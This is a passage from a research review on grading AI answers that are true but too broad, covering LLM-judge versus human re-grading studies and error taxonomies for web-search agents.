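A benchmark can also discourage class answers by listing every permitted label in the prompt. In *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers*, Kisel, Volkov and colleagues (2026) gave four models all 1,000 labels from ImageNet, a widely used collection of labelled photographs, and told them to choose one for each of 31,250 pictures. The models still gave some answers that weren't on the list, which exact-match scoring would mark wrong.

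Kisel and colleagues replaced each of these answers with the listed label closest to it in meaning. To find that label, a program converted the answer and all the labels into lists of numbers and compared them. The table shows how many percentage points this added with ImageNet's original labels and with corrected labels from the researchers' annotators.

| Model | Answers not on the list | Gain with original labels | Gain with corrected labels |
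|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-OneVision-72B | 26.8% | 9.3 | 10.1 |
| Qwen3-VL | 10.5% | 2.9 | 3.0 |
| GPT-4o | 5.3% | 1.0 | 1.1 |
| InternVL3.5 | 0.9% | 0.2 | 0.2 |

With the corrected labels, the method recovered 3,148 answers from LLaVA-OneVision and 49 from InternVL3.5. These counts exclude pictures with no valid label, for which any answer counted as correct. Kisel and colleagues didn't count how many of the recovered answers named the class, so the gains are an upper limit on the effect of accepting such answers in this test.

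The closest reported figure is the share of LLaVA-OneVision's off-list answers whose text formed part of a listed label, which was 36.3%. This would include the class answer "retriever" if "golden retriever" was on the list, but also "keyboard" as a short form of "computer keyboard". It would miss any class answer that isn't part of a label's text. It also includes answers that the matching step failed to recover, so it can't serve as an estimate of recovered class answers.

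Like a lenient entity linker, the method can give full marks to a class answer. If a model answers "warbler" and the nearest label is "golden-winged warbler", the program submits that species, though the model never named it. The model's answer is therefore marked correct only when the picture shows a golden-winged warbler.

In a version without the list, the prompt asked for the most specific label possible and warned against words such as "dog" and "bird". The program again matched each answer to the nearest ImageNet label. With the original labels, LLaVA-OneVision scored 62.0%, up from 52.7% when it had the list and the program matched its off-list answers. But GPT-4o fell from 76.4% to 70.9%.

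Multiple-choice questions prevent class answers if every option is specific, but they also make the task much easier. On a sample of 625 pictures, GPT-4o scored 99.6% when it chose among the original label and three random ones. It scored 90.7% when the other three were labels that another image classifier often confused with the original, and 74.7% when it chose among all 1,000 labels.

Even with a complete list, it isn't always clear what counts as a class answer. ImageNet has separate labels for weasels, minks, polecats and black-footed ferrets, but Kisel and colleagues note that Americans often use "weasel" for the whole family. Answering "weasel" for a photograph of a mink could therefore be naming the class correctly or misidentifying the animal. On 159 pictures from these four groups, GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 64.2% with the original labels to 84.3% with an expert's corrections.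 That increase reflects all kinds of labelling errors in these pictures, including minks and ferrets that ImageNet had labelled as weasels.

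## Human re-grading of automatically graded answers

The image studies used LLM judges and checked few of their decisions against human judgments, but several studies of text questions had people re-grade the automatically graded answers. The results depend partly on whether those people accept a true but broad answer such as "warbler".

### What people accepted and exact match rejected

The best-known early re-grading study is *Evaluating Open-Domain Question Answering in the Era of Large Language Models*, by Kamalloo, Dziri and colleagues (2023). They took 301 questions from NQ-Open, a standard set of factual questions, and collected 1,490 different answers from 12 systems. Two of the researchers marked each answer correct or incorrect. They could use a search engine but didn't know which system had produced an answer or whether it was a reference answer. They disagreed on 202 answers,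 and a third person settled those.

The table shows four of the systems. The LLM judge was InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model, which graded its own answers as well as those of other systems.

| System | Exact match | LLM judge | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT, no examples in the prompt | 12.6% | 77.1% | 71.4% |
| InstructGPT, 64 examples in the prompt | 33.9% | 67.8% | 75.8% |
| EMDR², which searches Wikipedia | 53.2% | 68.4% | 73.1% |
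| DPR, which searches Wikipedia | 45.9% | 55.1% | 58.8% |

EMDR² scored highest of the 12 systems under exact match, but InstructGPT with examples in its prompt came first when people graded the answers. Without examples, InstructGPT tended to write long statements, which nearly always fail exact match. For example, "Michael Jordan returned to the NBA in 1995" fails if the reference answer is "1995".

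Across all the systems, people accepted 493 answers that exact match had rejected. About half (50.3%) meant the same as a reference answer but used different words, and another 20.6% answered questions with several possible answers. A further 15.0%, or about 74 answers, differed from the reference answer in granularity.

Kamalloo and colleagues divide these granularity cases into dates and places. For example, they accept both "1960" and "July 4, 1960" for when the US flag gained its 50th star, and both "Camping World Stadium" and "Orlando, Florida" for where a football game was held. The category includes answers more or less detailed than the reference. It has no subcategory for class answers, so the 15.0% isn't an estimate of how many class answers people accepted. They also leave out some differences in detail, such as "the 16th century" against "1524", which they count as a numerical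 equivalence.

Granularity can explain only part of InstructGPT's rise from 12.6% to 71.4%, a difference of about 177 answers. The 74 granularity cases were spread over 12 systems, and even if all of them had come from InstructGPT, they would account for only 25 of the 59 percentage points.

### A judge with access to facts

LLM judges fixed most of the wording problems, but a judge that sees only the reference answers can still reject a correct answer missing from the reference list. In *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection*, Feng, Zhang and Chen (2026) found that such a judge made 66 false rejections ("strict errors") and five false acceptances ("lenient errors") on 624 answers used during development. On balance, these errors lowered measured accuracy by about 10 percentage points. Most of the false rejections involved incomplete reference lists.

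Their own grader, FactForm, also uses Wikipedia. A language model writes search queries from the question alone, then summarises the results in a short note. It doesn't have access to the answer at this stage, so the answer can't influence the evidence.

The judge then fills in a form, recording whether the reply commits to one answer and how that answer relates to the references. If the answer doesn't match the references, the judge checks whether the note supports or contradicts it, and if the note doesn't help, the judge uses its own knowledge. It also looks for false statements about what was asked. A program turns these choices into a score between 0 and 1, with 10% of the weight on the judge's overall estimate that the answer is correct.

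The form has a "coarser" category for answers less precise than every reference, including those that name a broader category. Before the final adjustments, a coarser answer earns 1 if the note supports it, 0 if the note contradicts it and 0.85 if the note does neither. One question asks where in Australia the character Dame Edna Everage comes from, and the reference is "Moonee Ponds", a suburb of Melbourne. The reply "Melbourne" got 0 from the reference-only judge and 0.98 from FactForm, and people marked it correct.

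Even after checking the facts, a judge has to decide how specific an answer should be. For example, a note that identifies a bird as a golden-winged warbler also establishes that it is a warbler, but "warbler" may not be specific enough to answer the question.

Feng and colleagues tested the finished grader on 998 new answers. People labelled 400 of them, including all 167 on which FactForm disagreed with at least one of three reference-only judges. The researchers weighted the results so that these difficult cases didn't count too heavily. The table covers the 384 answers that people marked correct or incorrect. The first column is the average score a grader gave to incorrect answers, and the second is how far its average score for correct answers fell short of 1.

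| Grader | Lenient error | Strict error |
|---|---|---|
| Exact match | 0.010 | 0.821 |
| PEDANTS | 0.318 | 0.164 |
| LLM judge, right or wrong | 0.027 | 0.198 |
| LLM judge, five-point scale | 0.071 | 0.161 |
| FactForm | 0.073 | 0.082 |

For a judge that only marks answers right or wrong, these are roughly the false-acceptance and false-rejection rates. By the misgrading formula, the judge in the third row would understate the accuracy of any system that is right more than about 12% of the time, and PEDANTS would overstate the accuracy of any system that is right less than about 66% of the time.

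FactForm's advantage came from answers that the references had wrongly excluded. When the dataset's labels already marked an answer correct, the right-or-wrong judge agreed with people more often than FactForm did. FactForm's note could also cause grading errors. One note described a gale as spanning forces 8 and 9 on the Beaufort scale, so FactForm accepted "9" when the correct answer was 8.

The labellers saw the question and the answer, but not the references, and looked up the facts themselves. They marked an answer correct if it answered what was asked without a material factual error, and incorrect if it contained such an error or left out a required part. They decided for themselves whether "warbler" left out a required part. The study has no separate figure for class answers. The closest is for coarser answers that couldn't be settled using the note, which also include places and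 dates. These made up about 0.4% of the answers, and people accepted 88% of them.

### Why the direction and placement of errors matter

Feng and colleagues focused mainly on how grading errors affect a later decision. A model can output a confidence figure for each answer, and researchers can adjust those figures with several rules. To choose among the rules, they often use the Brier score, the average squared difference between the confidence and the grade (1 for correct, 0 for incorrect). A lower score is better.

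Suppose a model's stated confidence in a correct answer is 1.00, and an adjustment rule lowers it to 0.72. If the grader marks the answer correct, the squared gaps are 0 and 0.08, so the original confidence looks better. If the grader wrongly rejects it, the gaps are 1 and 0.52, and the adjusted confidence looks better. In general, an error on one answer moves the comparison between rules A and B by:

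shift = −2 × (confidence under A − confidence under B) × (grade − correct label)

Here A is the adjusted rule, and the shift is −2 × (−0.28) × (−1), or −0.56. A negative shift favours A.

The formula shows that the effect of grading errors depends on more than their number. An error's direction determines which rule it favours. An error has no effect where the two rules give the same confidence, and a large effect where they differ widely. A hundred errors in different directions may largely cancel, while a few that all favour the same rule can change the choice.

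The clearest example was exact match, which rejected 48 of the 115 answers that people marked correct and accepted none of the 26 they marked incorrect, so all of its errors favoured lower confidence. The rules chosen with exact-match grades scored 0.239 Brier points better than the models' stated confidence under those grades, but 0.103 points worse under human labels. With these rules, a system that gave only answers with at least 80% confidence would have withheld 57 more correct answers per 100 and only 8 more wrong ones. In a repeat with new questions, the loss under human labels was only 0.017 points and could have been due to chance.

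LLM judges chose the same rule as people did on the full set of 141 answers, but not always on parts of it. In one group of 20 answers, a five-point judge chose the wrong rule every time. The researchers then shuffled its errors among answers with the same human label, without changing their number or size. The judge chose the wrong rule in only 8.2% of the shuffles, so most of the problem came from which answers had the errors.

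Answers that name only a broad class can cause errors of this kind. If a judge rejects such an answer even though it is true, as WorldVQA's judge does with "flower", the error favours whichever rule most lowers the model's confidence in that answer.

### A legal judge that was stricter than people

The same bias towards rejection appears in *Beyond Case Law* (Chae, Yeom and colleagues, 2026), which presents a benchmark on South Korean fire-safety law. GPT-4o answered questions that members of the public had sent to the National Fire Agency, and a separate GPT-4o call graded each answer against the agency's official reply. Two of the researchers then graded the answers themselves. The paper reports percentages but not the number of answers.

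| | People: correct | People: incorrect | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge: correct | 61.2% | 0.9% | 62.1% |
| Judge: incorrect | 10.8% | 27.1% | 37.9% |
| Total | 72.0% | 28.0% | 100% |

The judge and the people agreed on 88.3% of GPT-4o's answers, but false rejections outnumbered false acceptances by twelve to one. The judge rejected 15.0% of the answers that people accepted (10.8 of 72.0 percentage points) and accepted 3.2% of those they rejected (0.9 of 28.0 points). As a result, it put GPT-4o's accuracy at 62.1%, compared with 72.0% under human grading. These rates may differ for other models in the benchmark.

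Chae and colleagues suggest that the judge may reject a factually consistent but underspecified answer that a person would accept. This would fit class answers well, but they mention it only in general terms. When they analysed the disagreements more closely, however, they found that the judge mostly penalised answers with more detail than the official reply. In their example, someone asked whether fire detectors are ever unnecessary on a vehicle ramp open to the outside air. The official reply named one exemption that might apply and advised asking the local fire station. GPT-4o listed eight kinds of exempt location, and the judge marked its answer wrong.

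People were sometimes stricter than the judge about vague answers. Chae and colleagues report that the judge often accepted generic answers that lacked a necessary name, such as the Ministry of National Defense, and that people rejected these as imprecise. False acceptances were rare overall, however.

The human graders had the official reply and the relevant legal documents. The judge's instructions required an answer to be factually correct and "sufficiently comprehensive" compared with the official reply. The study doesn't give separate counts for class answers or underspecified answers, so the 10.8% can't be attributed to either.

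### Judges that were too lenient

Other judges accept answers that people reject. In the results from Kamalloo and colleagues, the InstructGPT judge was stricter than people on most systems, but it overstated InstructGPT's accuracy at answering without examples by 5.7 points. It accepted 30 long answers that people had rejected, and these errors came from invented details rather than vagueness. GPT-4 accepted nine of the 30. The InstructGPT judge also ranked InstructGPT without examples above the version with examples, while people ranked them the other way round.

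*RUMBA* (the Russian User Memory Benchmark), by Shevtsova, Glebkina and colleagues (2026), shows that two judges can follow the same rubric and err in opposite directions. It has 1,543 questions about facts from long conversations between a user and an assistant, in Russian and in English translation. The model POLLUX graded the Russian answers, and DeepSeek-R1 graded the English ones. A linguist examined the cases where a judge's label differed from a human's.

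| | POLLUX (Russian) | DeepSeek-R1 (English) |
|---|---|---|
| All labelling errors | 77 | 96 |
| Acceptable answers marked wrong | 37 | 11 |
| Unacceptable answers marked right | 21 | 36 |

The last two rows don't add up to the first because some errors, such as labelling a wrong answer "incomplete", didn't affect whether the answer counted as right or wrong.

On balance, the errors lowered the Russian score by 16 answers, or 1.0 percentage point, and raised the English score by 25 answers, or 1.6 points. If the judges made similar errors on other systems' answers, a system with the same true accuracy in both languages would score 2.7 points higher in English. Some reported differences are about this large. GPT-4.1 mini, for example, scored 60.1% in Russian and 62.9% in English when it had the whole conversation. Because each language had its own judge, the results can't show whether the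 language or the judge caused the difference.

The human labels use the same four categories as the judges' rubric: wrong, incomplete, correct, and correct with unsupported extra detail. None is specifically for class answers such as "warbler", which could count as incomplete or wrong. DeepSeek-R1 accepted only four answers that people had labelled incomplete, and POLLUX accepted none. POLLUX more often made the reverse mistake, labelling 19 correct answers incomplete.

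### Instructions that allow or forbid vague answers

Some judges accept broad answers because their instructions permit it. *The Curious Case of Factual (Mis)Alignment between LLMs' Short- and Long-Form Answers* (Obaid ul Islam, Lauscher and Glavaš, 2025) presents SLAQ, a benchmark that tests whether models answer a question equally well on its own and as part of a longer request. The judge's instructions allow an answer more general than the reference if it still accurately answers the question and doesn't change the essential fact.

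A separate rule allows "correct vagueness". One example asks how to obtain a fractal-like shape. The reference is "Finite subdivision rule", and the judge should accept an answer about repeating a pattern at different scales. Another asks what a shape must divide into to be symmetric. The reference is "Two or more identical pieces", and the judge should accept "two halves". That answer gives a definite number of pieces but omits that they must be identical, so it isn't really vaguer than the reference, and a judge could draw quite different lessons from the two examples.

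The table compares these instructions with others and shows how each would probably treat "warbler" when the reference is "golden-winged warbler".

| Judge | Rule for a broad answer | Probable result for "warbler" |
|---|---|---|
| SLAQ | Acceptable if it still answers the question | Depends on the question's wording |
| WorldVQA | Incorrect if coarser than the reference | Wrong |
| RUMBA | Incorrect if required information is missing | Wrong |
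| Legal benchmark | Must be sufficiently comprehensive | Probably wrong |
| Reference-only judge in the FactForm study | Must be complete and sufficiently precise | Wrong |
| FactForm | Has its own category, which the judge checks against facts | Full, partial or no credit |

SLAQ's rule is closest to the quiz judges' practice of considering how much precision a question requires, but two judges may disagree about how much that is. WorldVQA's rule is easier to apply consistently, but it rejects broad answers even when the question doesn't require more detail.

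Obaid ul Islam and colleagues compared their judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, with a human annotator on 250 short questions and on the same 250 facts within longer answers. The judge and the annotator agreed on 92.0% of the short questions and 94.8% of the facts in longer answers. The researchers had developed the grading rules on a different set of 50 topics. They describe one set of conditions for correct answers and no separate standard for the annotator. They report agreement across all kinds of answers and do not separately count class answers or decisions that relied on "correct vagueness".

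None of these comparisons isolates the effect of a vagueness rule by regrading the same answers with only that rule changed. The FactForm study comes fairly close, because two of its reference-only judges used the same model and saw the same answers, but one graded on a five-point scale that allowed partial credit and the other marked answers only right or wrong. Allowing partial credit reduced the strict error from 0.198 to 0.161 but increased the lenient error from 0.027 to 0.071. The average of the two errors hardly changed (0.112 without partial credit and 0.116 with it), so partial credit mostly replaced strict errors with lenient ones.

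### What an "unknown" grade adds

A judge can also be allowed to leave an answer undecided. *The FACTS Leaderboard*, by Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues (2025), includes 2,104 questions that models answer from memory. The judge for these questions uses SimpleQA's three grades, with slightly different examples, and a fourth grade, "unknown", for when it can't tell whether the reply matches the reference. SimpleQA Verified also revised SimpleQA's grader.

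The new grade, "unknown", records the judge's difficulty in grading a reply, whereas "not attempted" describes the reply itself. One question in the set is "kevin abstract hometown", with the reference answer "Corpus Christi, Texas". If a model replied "Texas", a judge following SimpleQA's definitions should choose "not attempted", because the reply is compatible with the reference but incomplete. A judge unable to determine whether the state is enough could instead choose "unknown", which would flag the reply for a person to check.

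Cheng and colleagues found that the extra grade made the judge more accurate, but they don't say by how much. They report how often models declined to answer, but not how often the judge chose "unknown", and they don't count class answers separately. A model's accuracy is the share of its replies graded correct, so a reply graded "unknown" still lowers it.

This treatment could lower scores unfairly. Feng and colleagues examined earlier graders with a similar "cannot judge" option and found that people had marked 79% to 89% of the answers in that category correct. These percentages are imprecise because each grader had used the option for only 9 to 28 answers. The graders also used it inconsistently, often giving the same answer a different grade on a second run. Use of the option can also vary greatly between models. With the same instructions for reference-only grading, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash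 left about 0.5% of answers unscored, while GPT-6.1 Terra left between 8% and 13% unscored.

Another part of FACTS separates vague answers from false ones more directly. For questions about images, people list the essential facts for a good answer. The judge then checks separately whether a reply covers those facts and whether it contradicts anything. One question asks for the genus of a butterfly called *Racta apella*. The reply "a skipper butterfly" would fail on coverage but contradict nothing, because *Racta* belongs to the skipper family. A reply that named the wrong genus would fail both checks. Replies that fail only on coverage would include refusals and other incomplete replies as well as class answers, but looking only at these would narrow the search considerably.

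People checked the coverage judgements by marking whether the reply supported each essential fact. The automatic judge passed 64.2% of the replies that people considered sufficiently complete and about 17% of those they considered incomplete. Deciding whether an answer contains enough information is evidently hard for an automatic judge, even with an explicit list of what to look for.

### Whether agreement between two judges shows that they are right

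For the questions answered from memory, Cheng and colleagues compared their judge, Gemini 2.5 Pro, with a panel of three models rather than with human graders. The panel ranked the evaluated models in the same order. This is evidence that the ranking doesn't depend on one judge, although Gemini 2.5 Pro was also on the panel. It doesn't show that the grades are correct, because all the judges used the same reference answers and could share the same mistakes.

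Disagreement between two judges reveals more about their errors than agreement does. If they disagree on 10% of right-or-wrong decisions, one of them must be wrong each time, so at least one has an error rate of 5% or more. Agreement gives no such bound, because the judges could both be right or both be wrong. For example, two judges who reject every reply of "warbler" agree perfectly on those replies, whether or not the test was meant to require a species.

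Grading repeatedly with the same judge has a similar weakness. FACTS averages three grades from Gemini 2.5 Pro for each reply, which reduces random variation but can't correct a mistake that the judge makes every time.

Feng and colleagues found a case in which two models' scores were closer to each other under the less accurate grading methods. They ran FactForm and two reference-only judges with both DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and GPT-6.1 Terra. The two models' scores differed by an average of 0.020 and 0.021 for the reference-only judges and 0.033 for FactForm. But with DeepSeek as the judge, the reference-only methods were further from the human labels, and their lenient and strict errors averaged 0.116 for each method, compared with 0.077 for FactForm.

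That advantage didn't carry over to GPT-6.1 Terra. On the 285 human-labelled answers that all the methods scored with Terra, FactForm's error was 0.071, compared with 0.050 to 0.051 for the three reference-only judges. The differences could be due to chance, and these answers were easier than the full set because Terra had declined to score many of the disputed ones.

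## Errors in the recorded runs of search agents

Researchers can look through a search agent's trajectory for the step that led to an answer of the wrong kind.

Here is an invented question: "The first warden of a marsh reserve that opened in 1962 later wrote a book about one bird. Which species is it?" In this example, the warden is Ada Pell, and her book, *Gold on the Wing*, is about the golden-winged warbler. An agent has to find the reserve, the warden, the book and then the bird. The table shows four ways it could produce an answer-type mismatch.

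| Where the run goes wrong | What the agent does | Final answer | Kind of answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| It misreads the type cue | Treats the question as "What is the book about?" | "bird migration" | Wrong-type answer |
| It builds the wrong candidate set | Lists groups of birds that live in marshes and picks the likeliest | "New World warblers" | Class answer |
| It settles on an intermediate entity | Confirms who the warden was and stops | "Ada Pell" | Wrong-type answer |
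| It finds the target but reports its category | Opens a review that names the species, then shortens the name | "a warbler" | Class answer |

These errors can occur together. An agent that misreads the cue will probably also build the wrong candidate set, and whoever labels the run then has to decide which mistake to count.

### Real runs that resemble the four routes

*SearchAuditor* (Liang, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a study of 1,243 failed runs by eight openly available models, includes a good example of a misread cue. One question asked for the smallest cube number that is the sum of two different positive cubes in two different ways. No such number exists, because no cube is the sum of two positive cubes. The agent first read the question correctly and noted that 1729, the smallest number that is a sum of two positive cubes in two ways, isn't a cube (12³ is 1728). It later reasoned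 that quiz writers often use "cube number" loosely, and it answered 1729. The answer is a number, but it is the wrong type because the question asked for a cube.

*K-BrowseComp* (2026), a benchmark of browsing questions set in Korean contexts, provides evidence for the third route. Its analysis describes agents that followed a plausible series of searches but gave an intermediate result the wrong role. This was most visible when the question moved from one type of entity to another, as the invented question moves from a reserve to a person, a book and a bird.

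The fourth route requires the agent to have found the target. Liang and colleagues found the reference answer word for word in the retrieved text of 25.0% of the failed runs. So this route can explain at most about a quarter of those failures, not counting runs in which the agent found the target under another name. The true share is probably much smaller, because an agent that has seen the right name can also fail by choosing a different one.

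*ArcticSwarm* (2026) sorts 335 wrong answers that GPT-5 agents gave on BrowseComp, a benchmark of facts that are very hard to find online. In 169 cases (50.4%), the agents confidently named a different entity, and in 64% of those the reference answer appeared somewhere in the trajectory. In a sample of 40 such runs, the wrong answer also appeared at least three times in each, so the agents had seen both candidates and picked the wrong one. The paper has no category for class answers. It might count "warbler" as a near miss, a category that includes answers sharing many words or letters with the reference, but it would probably count "bird" as a different entity.

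Estimates of how often the search itself causes a failure vary widely, and much of the difference comes from how the studies define a search failure. *Explore Before Committing* (2026) attributes about 78% of failed BrowseComp runs to the exploration stage, counting any run in which the agent took a wrong direction early and couldn't recover. Liang and colleagues, who studied five benchmarks, attribute only 22.8% of failures to gaps in the search, counting only runs in which the agent never looked for or opened the decisive evidence. Neither figure separates runs in which the agent searched for the wrong type of thing from runs in which it found the wrong thing of the right type.

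*Search, Inspect, Fetch* (2026) uses a more mechanical test by checking whether the agent opened a page that contains the needed evidence. On two sets of Wikipedia questions, agents opened such a page but gave a wrong answer for 48.2% to 60.1% of the questions. These cases would include an agent that read about the golden-winged warbler and answered "a warbler". But answers were graded by exact match, so the figures also include correct answers worded differently from the reference answer.

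### How TELBench's creators labelled 2,790 runs

*Where Do Deep-Research Agents Go Wrong?* (Wang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed study of agents' mistakes, and it covers successful runs as well as failed ones. It used 465 tasks from BrowseComp, GAIA (a test of general-purpose assistants) and XBench (a Chinese test of searching and tool use). GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5 each attempted every task in two frameworks, MiroFlow and OAgent, which organise an agent's searches and other steps. This produced 2,790 recorded runs. All three models date from 2025, so the error rates may not apply to the newest agents.

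The researchers divided each trajectory into spans, stretches of work with a single local goal. A new span began when the agent changed what it was searching for, which candidates it was considering or what it was trying to verify. Repeated searches for the same thing stayed in one span.

They then labelled each span as an error or not. An error span had to introduce, rely on or repeat a mistaken or unsupported judgement that affected the path to the answer. Failed searches, tentative guesses and mistakes that the agent later corrected didn't count. In the invented example, a search for "birds of the marsh reserve" would be harmless, but a span in which the agent concluded that the book was about New World warblers without opening any page about it would be an error.

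Two language models from different families proposed the error spans in each run. Two human experts from a group of seven then checked the proposals against the full run, corrected them and added any spans the models missed. Each of the seven spent more than 300 hours on the work. The experts could see the reference answer, which may have made mistakes easier to notice in failed runs than in successful ones.

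At least one error span appeared in 1,890 runs, or 67.7% of the total. The rate was 97.3% for runs that ended in a wrong answer and 36.9% for runs that ended in a correct one. These figures imply that about half of all runs ended in a wrong answer. Because an agent can make a mistake and still answer correctly, a count of misread type cues would overstate the number of wrong-type answers.

Errors were rare while agents were searching and common when they committed to an answer. Errors made up 2.9% of retrieval spans, compared with 60.5% of spans in which the agent chose between candidates and 51.8% of those in which it wrote its final answer. Part of this contrast follows from the definition of an error, since a search that doesn't commit the agent to anything can't count as one.

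### Candidate-scope and constraint-semantics errors

Wang and colleagues also gave each error span one of 18 fault labels. To create the labels, they had three language models explain why each span was wrong, reduced the explanations to 4,631 short reasons, grouped these in several rounds, and adjusted the final list by hand.

Two of the 18 faults come closest to answer-type mismatch. In a candidate-scope error, the agent considers the wrong set of possible answers or leaves some out. In a constraint-semantics error, it misunderstands a condition in the question. The paper's appendix does not define each term separately, but the surrounding descriptions and examples make the meanings fairly clear.

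Candidate-scope errors occurred mostly during retrieval, while errors about conditions were more common when the agent was making a decision. Wang and colleagues report that gaps in evidence were the most frequent fault, but that these two errors were more strongly associated with a wrong final answer. This is plausible because an agent with weak evidence may still have the right candidate, while an agent with the wrong candidate set may never consider it. Harder questions could also cause both the errors and the wrong answers, so the association doesn't show how many runs would have succeeded without the errors.

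In one run, the agent made a candidate-scope error on a question that asked which of the fruits in a still life by Janet Fish were also on an ocean liner's breakfast menu in October 1949. The agent found a partial description of the painting, which listed watermelon, pears and lemons, and treated the list as complete. The reference answer was "pears, bananas". Later search results mentioned bananas, but the agent decided that the painting had none and that the question must be mistaken. The agent was looking for fruits throughout and missed one, so this was not an answer-type mismatch.

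In another run, the question specified when the loser of a snooker match had turned professional, but the agent checked this condition against the winner. The error resembles settling on an intermediate entity, since the agent attached a true fact to the wrong person, but the question asked for a points total, not a player's name. None of the three runs that Wang and colleagues describe in detail is a clear case of answer-type mismatch.

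### Finding the errors automatically

Wang and colleagues selected 1,000 of the runs with errors to make TELBench, which tests whether a language model can find the error spans. The model receives the question and the run but not the reference answer.

They also built DRIFT, which works through a run in three steps. A language model first lists the claims that the agent relied on and where each one began to matter. It then checks whether anything in the run supports each claim. Finally, it traces which later spans depended on the unsupported claims. In the invented example, DRIFT should find no support for the claim "the book is about New World warblers" and mark both the span that introduced the claim and the final answer that repeated it.

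The main score is F1, calculated here from error spans instead of words. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 21.9% when simply asked to find the errors and 54.9% with DRIFT. GPT-5.4 rose from 33.9% to 52.5%. Finding the first error in a run was much harder. Even with DRIFT, Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so in only 24.1% of runs and GPT-5.4 in only 20.8%. Wang and colleagues didn't test whether DRIFT helps agents answer more questions correctly.

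### Where other taxonomies would put a class answer

Wan, Fang and colleagues built a taxonomy of errors from runs on WebAggregatorQA, a benchmark that requires agents to gather and combine information from the web. Their paper, *Inference-Time Scaling of Verification* (2026), describes 90 runs by an agent based on Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Slightly more than half of the runs failed. Two people compared each failed run with a human solution and listed every specific mistake. On average, 63.0% of the mistakes on one person's list were also on the other's. The merged list had 555 mistakes, or about 12 per failed run.

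The researchers sorted these errors into five classes and 13 subclasses. The most common class was errors in finding sources, which includes consulting the wrong evidence and relying on generic searches. Reasoning errors, such as premature conclusions, came second. The other classes were misunderstanding the problem, carrying out actions incorrectly and running out of steps.

Another taxonomy, from a 2026 workshop on failures in AI agents, gives each deep-search run a main type of error. Yu, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking and Error Analysis of Deep Search and Deep Research LLM Agents*, separate technical faults, such as badly formed tool calls, from five errors in how the agent searches:

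- **Observation neglect:** the agent retrieves useful evidence but doesn't use it.
- **Surface-level skimming:** it relies on search snippets and doesn't open the pages.
- **Premature stopping:** it answers before it has all the evidence it needs.
- **Rabbit hole trap:** it spends many steps on irrelevant pages or repeats itself.
- **Ineffective query:** its searches are too vague or don't fit the task.

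The main error depended heavily on the model. GPT-5-mini stopped too early in 174 of its 290 runs with errors. MiroThinker-30B, an openly available model, more often wrote ineffective queries on BrowseComp and its Chinese counterpart.

GPT-5 assigned these labels under instructions to check mainly whether the agent had retrieved the necessary information. An agent that retrieved the name "golden-winged warbler" and then answered "a warbler" could therefore be labeled as having made no error. On the Chinese BrowseComp, 45 of MiroThinker's runs were labeled as having no error but only 42 of its answers were correct, so at least three runs with that label ended in wrong answers. Yu and colleagues don't report what those answers were.

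One of Liang and colleagues' six causes of failure explicitly mentions the type of answer. "Entity-relation misbinding" means attaching a fact to the wrong entity, relation, role or "answer slot" (the kind of thing the question asks for). It accounted for 141 of the 1,243 failures (11.3%), but most of its listed examples are other mistakes, such as confusing two people with the same name. The 11.3% isn't an upper limit on answer-type mismatches either, because Liang and colleagues put at least one mismatch, the answer 1729, under "constraint neglect", which means accepting an answer that breaks an explicit condition.

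The next table shows where each taxonomy would probably place the four invented runs. These placements are inferences from the published descriptions.

| Final answer and route | Wang and colleagues | Wan and colleagues | Yu and colleagues | Liang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Bird migration", after a misread cue | Constraint semantics | Problem understanding | No clear category | Constraint neglect |
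| "New World warblers", from the wrong candidate set | Candidate scope | Finding sources | Ineffective query | Search coverage gap |
| "Ada Pell", an intermediate entity | Entity mapping | Reasoning | Premature stopping | Entity-relation misbinding |
| "A warbler", after finding the species | Omitted check of a condition | Reasoning | Observation neglect or no error | Constraint neglect or misbinding |

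None of these taxonomies has a separate category for answer-type mismatch, and neither does an older one, *TRAIL* (Deshpande, Gangal and colleagues, 2025), which is based on 841 errors in 148 agent runs. *TRAIL*'s closest categories are misidentifying the problem and not following instructions.

The rate of answer-type mismatch among agents can't be calculated from the published counts, because the labels describe how a run went wrong, not what type of answer it gave. An agent with the wrong candidate set might answer "New World warblers", which is a class answer, or "blue-winged warbler", which is a wrong answer of the right type. Both runs would get the same label. Adding up the most relevant labels would therefore include many answers of the right type and still miss mismatches under other labels.

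The choice of runs causes another problem. Liang and colleagues discarded 431 of 1,674 failed runs. Some had acceptable answers that differed from the reference only in name, unit, rounding or format, and others had ambiguous questions or outdated references. Some of the discarded answers may have been true but broad. Studies that keep such runs instead count some sound runs as failures, because some reference answers are faulty, including some in BrowseComp.

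Measuring the rate would be fairly simple. Someone would compare each final answer with the type the question asks for, and record whether it is a class answer, another type altogether or a wrong answer of the right type. They wouldn't need to read the trajectories, which average 65,000 tokens each in Liang and colleagues' collection.

### Checking the answer against the question

Like Watson's type checks, one tested remedy compares an answer with the type the question asks for. Liang and colleagues' SearchAuditor method uses a language model to review a failed run in three ways. One review names the answer slot and lists each condition in the question separately. It then marks each condition as supported, contradicted or unchecked, and looks back for the earliest step where the agent mishandled a condition. Another works forward through the run, and the third considers the run as a whole.

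In the invented example, the answer must be a bird species. This should immediately rule out "Ada Pell" and "bird migration", but "a warbler" is harder to catch. Watson also had difficulty with this kind of mismatch.

The model next compares the three reviews and chooses the step where the run went wrong. It then writes instructions for the agent, which resumes from that step. The instructions describe what to check or search for without giving the answer.

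Liang and colleagues tested this on 335 questions about recent facts, with GPT-5.5 as the reviewing model. The table shows accuracy for two agents.

| What the researchers did after a failed run | Kimi K2.6 | Quest-35B |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 34.0% | 9.0% |
| Started again from the question | 40.0% | 13.4% |
| Resumed with a general hint to reconsider | 37.6% | 13.1% |
| Resumed with SearchAuditor's instructions | 45.1% | 18.2% |

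SearchAuditor raised Kimi's accuracy by 11.0 points, but a second attempt without help raised it by 6.0. The instructions therefore added about 5 points beyond the benefit of trying again, and the difference was similar for Quest.

Liang and colleagues also applied the method only to runs they already knew had failed. An agent in ordinary use doesn't know whether its run has failed, so it might change correct answers too. The gain also covers every kind of mistake, not only answer-type mismatches. In a separate test on 300 failed runs, replacing the review of the answer slot and conditions with another general review reduced the share of fully correct diagnoses and instructions from 31.7% to 27.7%. They didn't test the answer slot separately from the other conditions.

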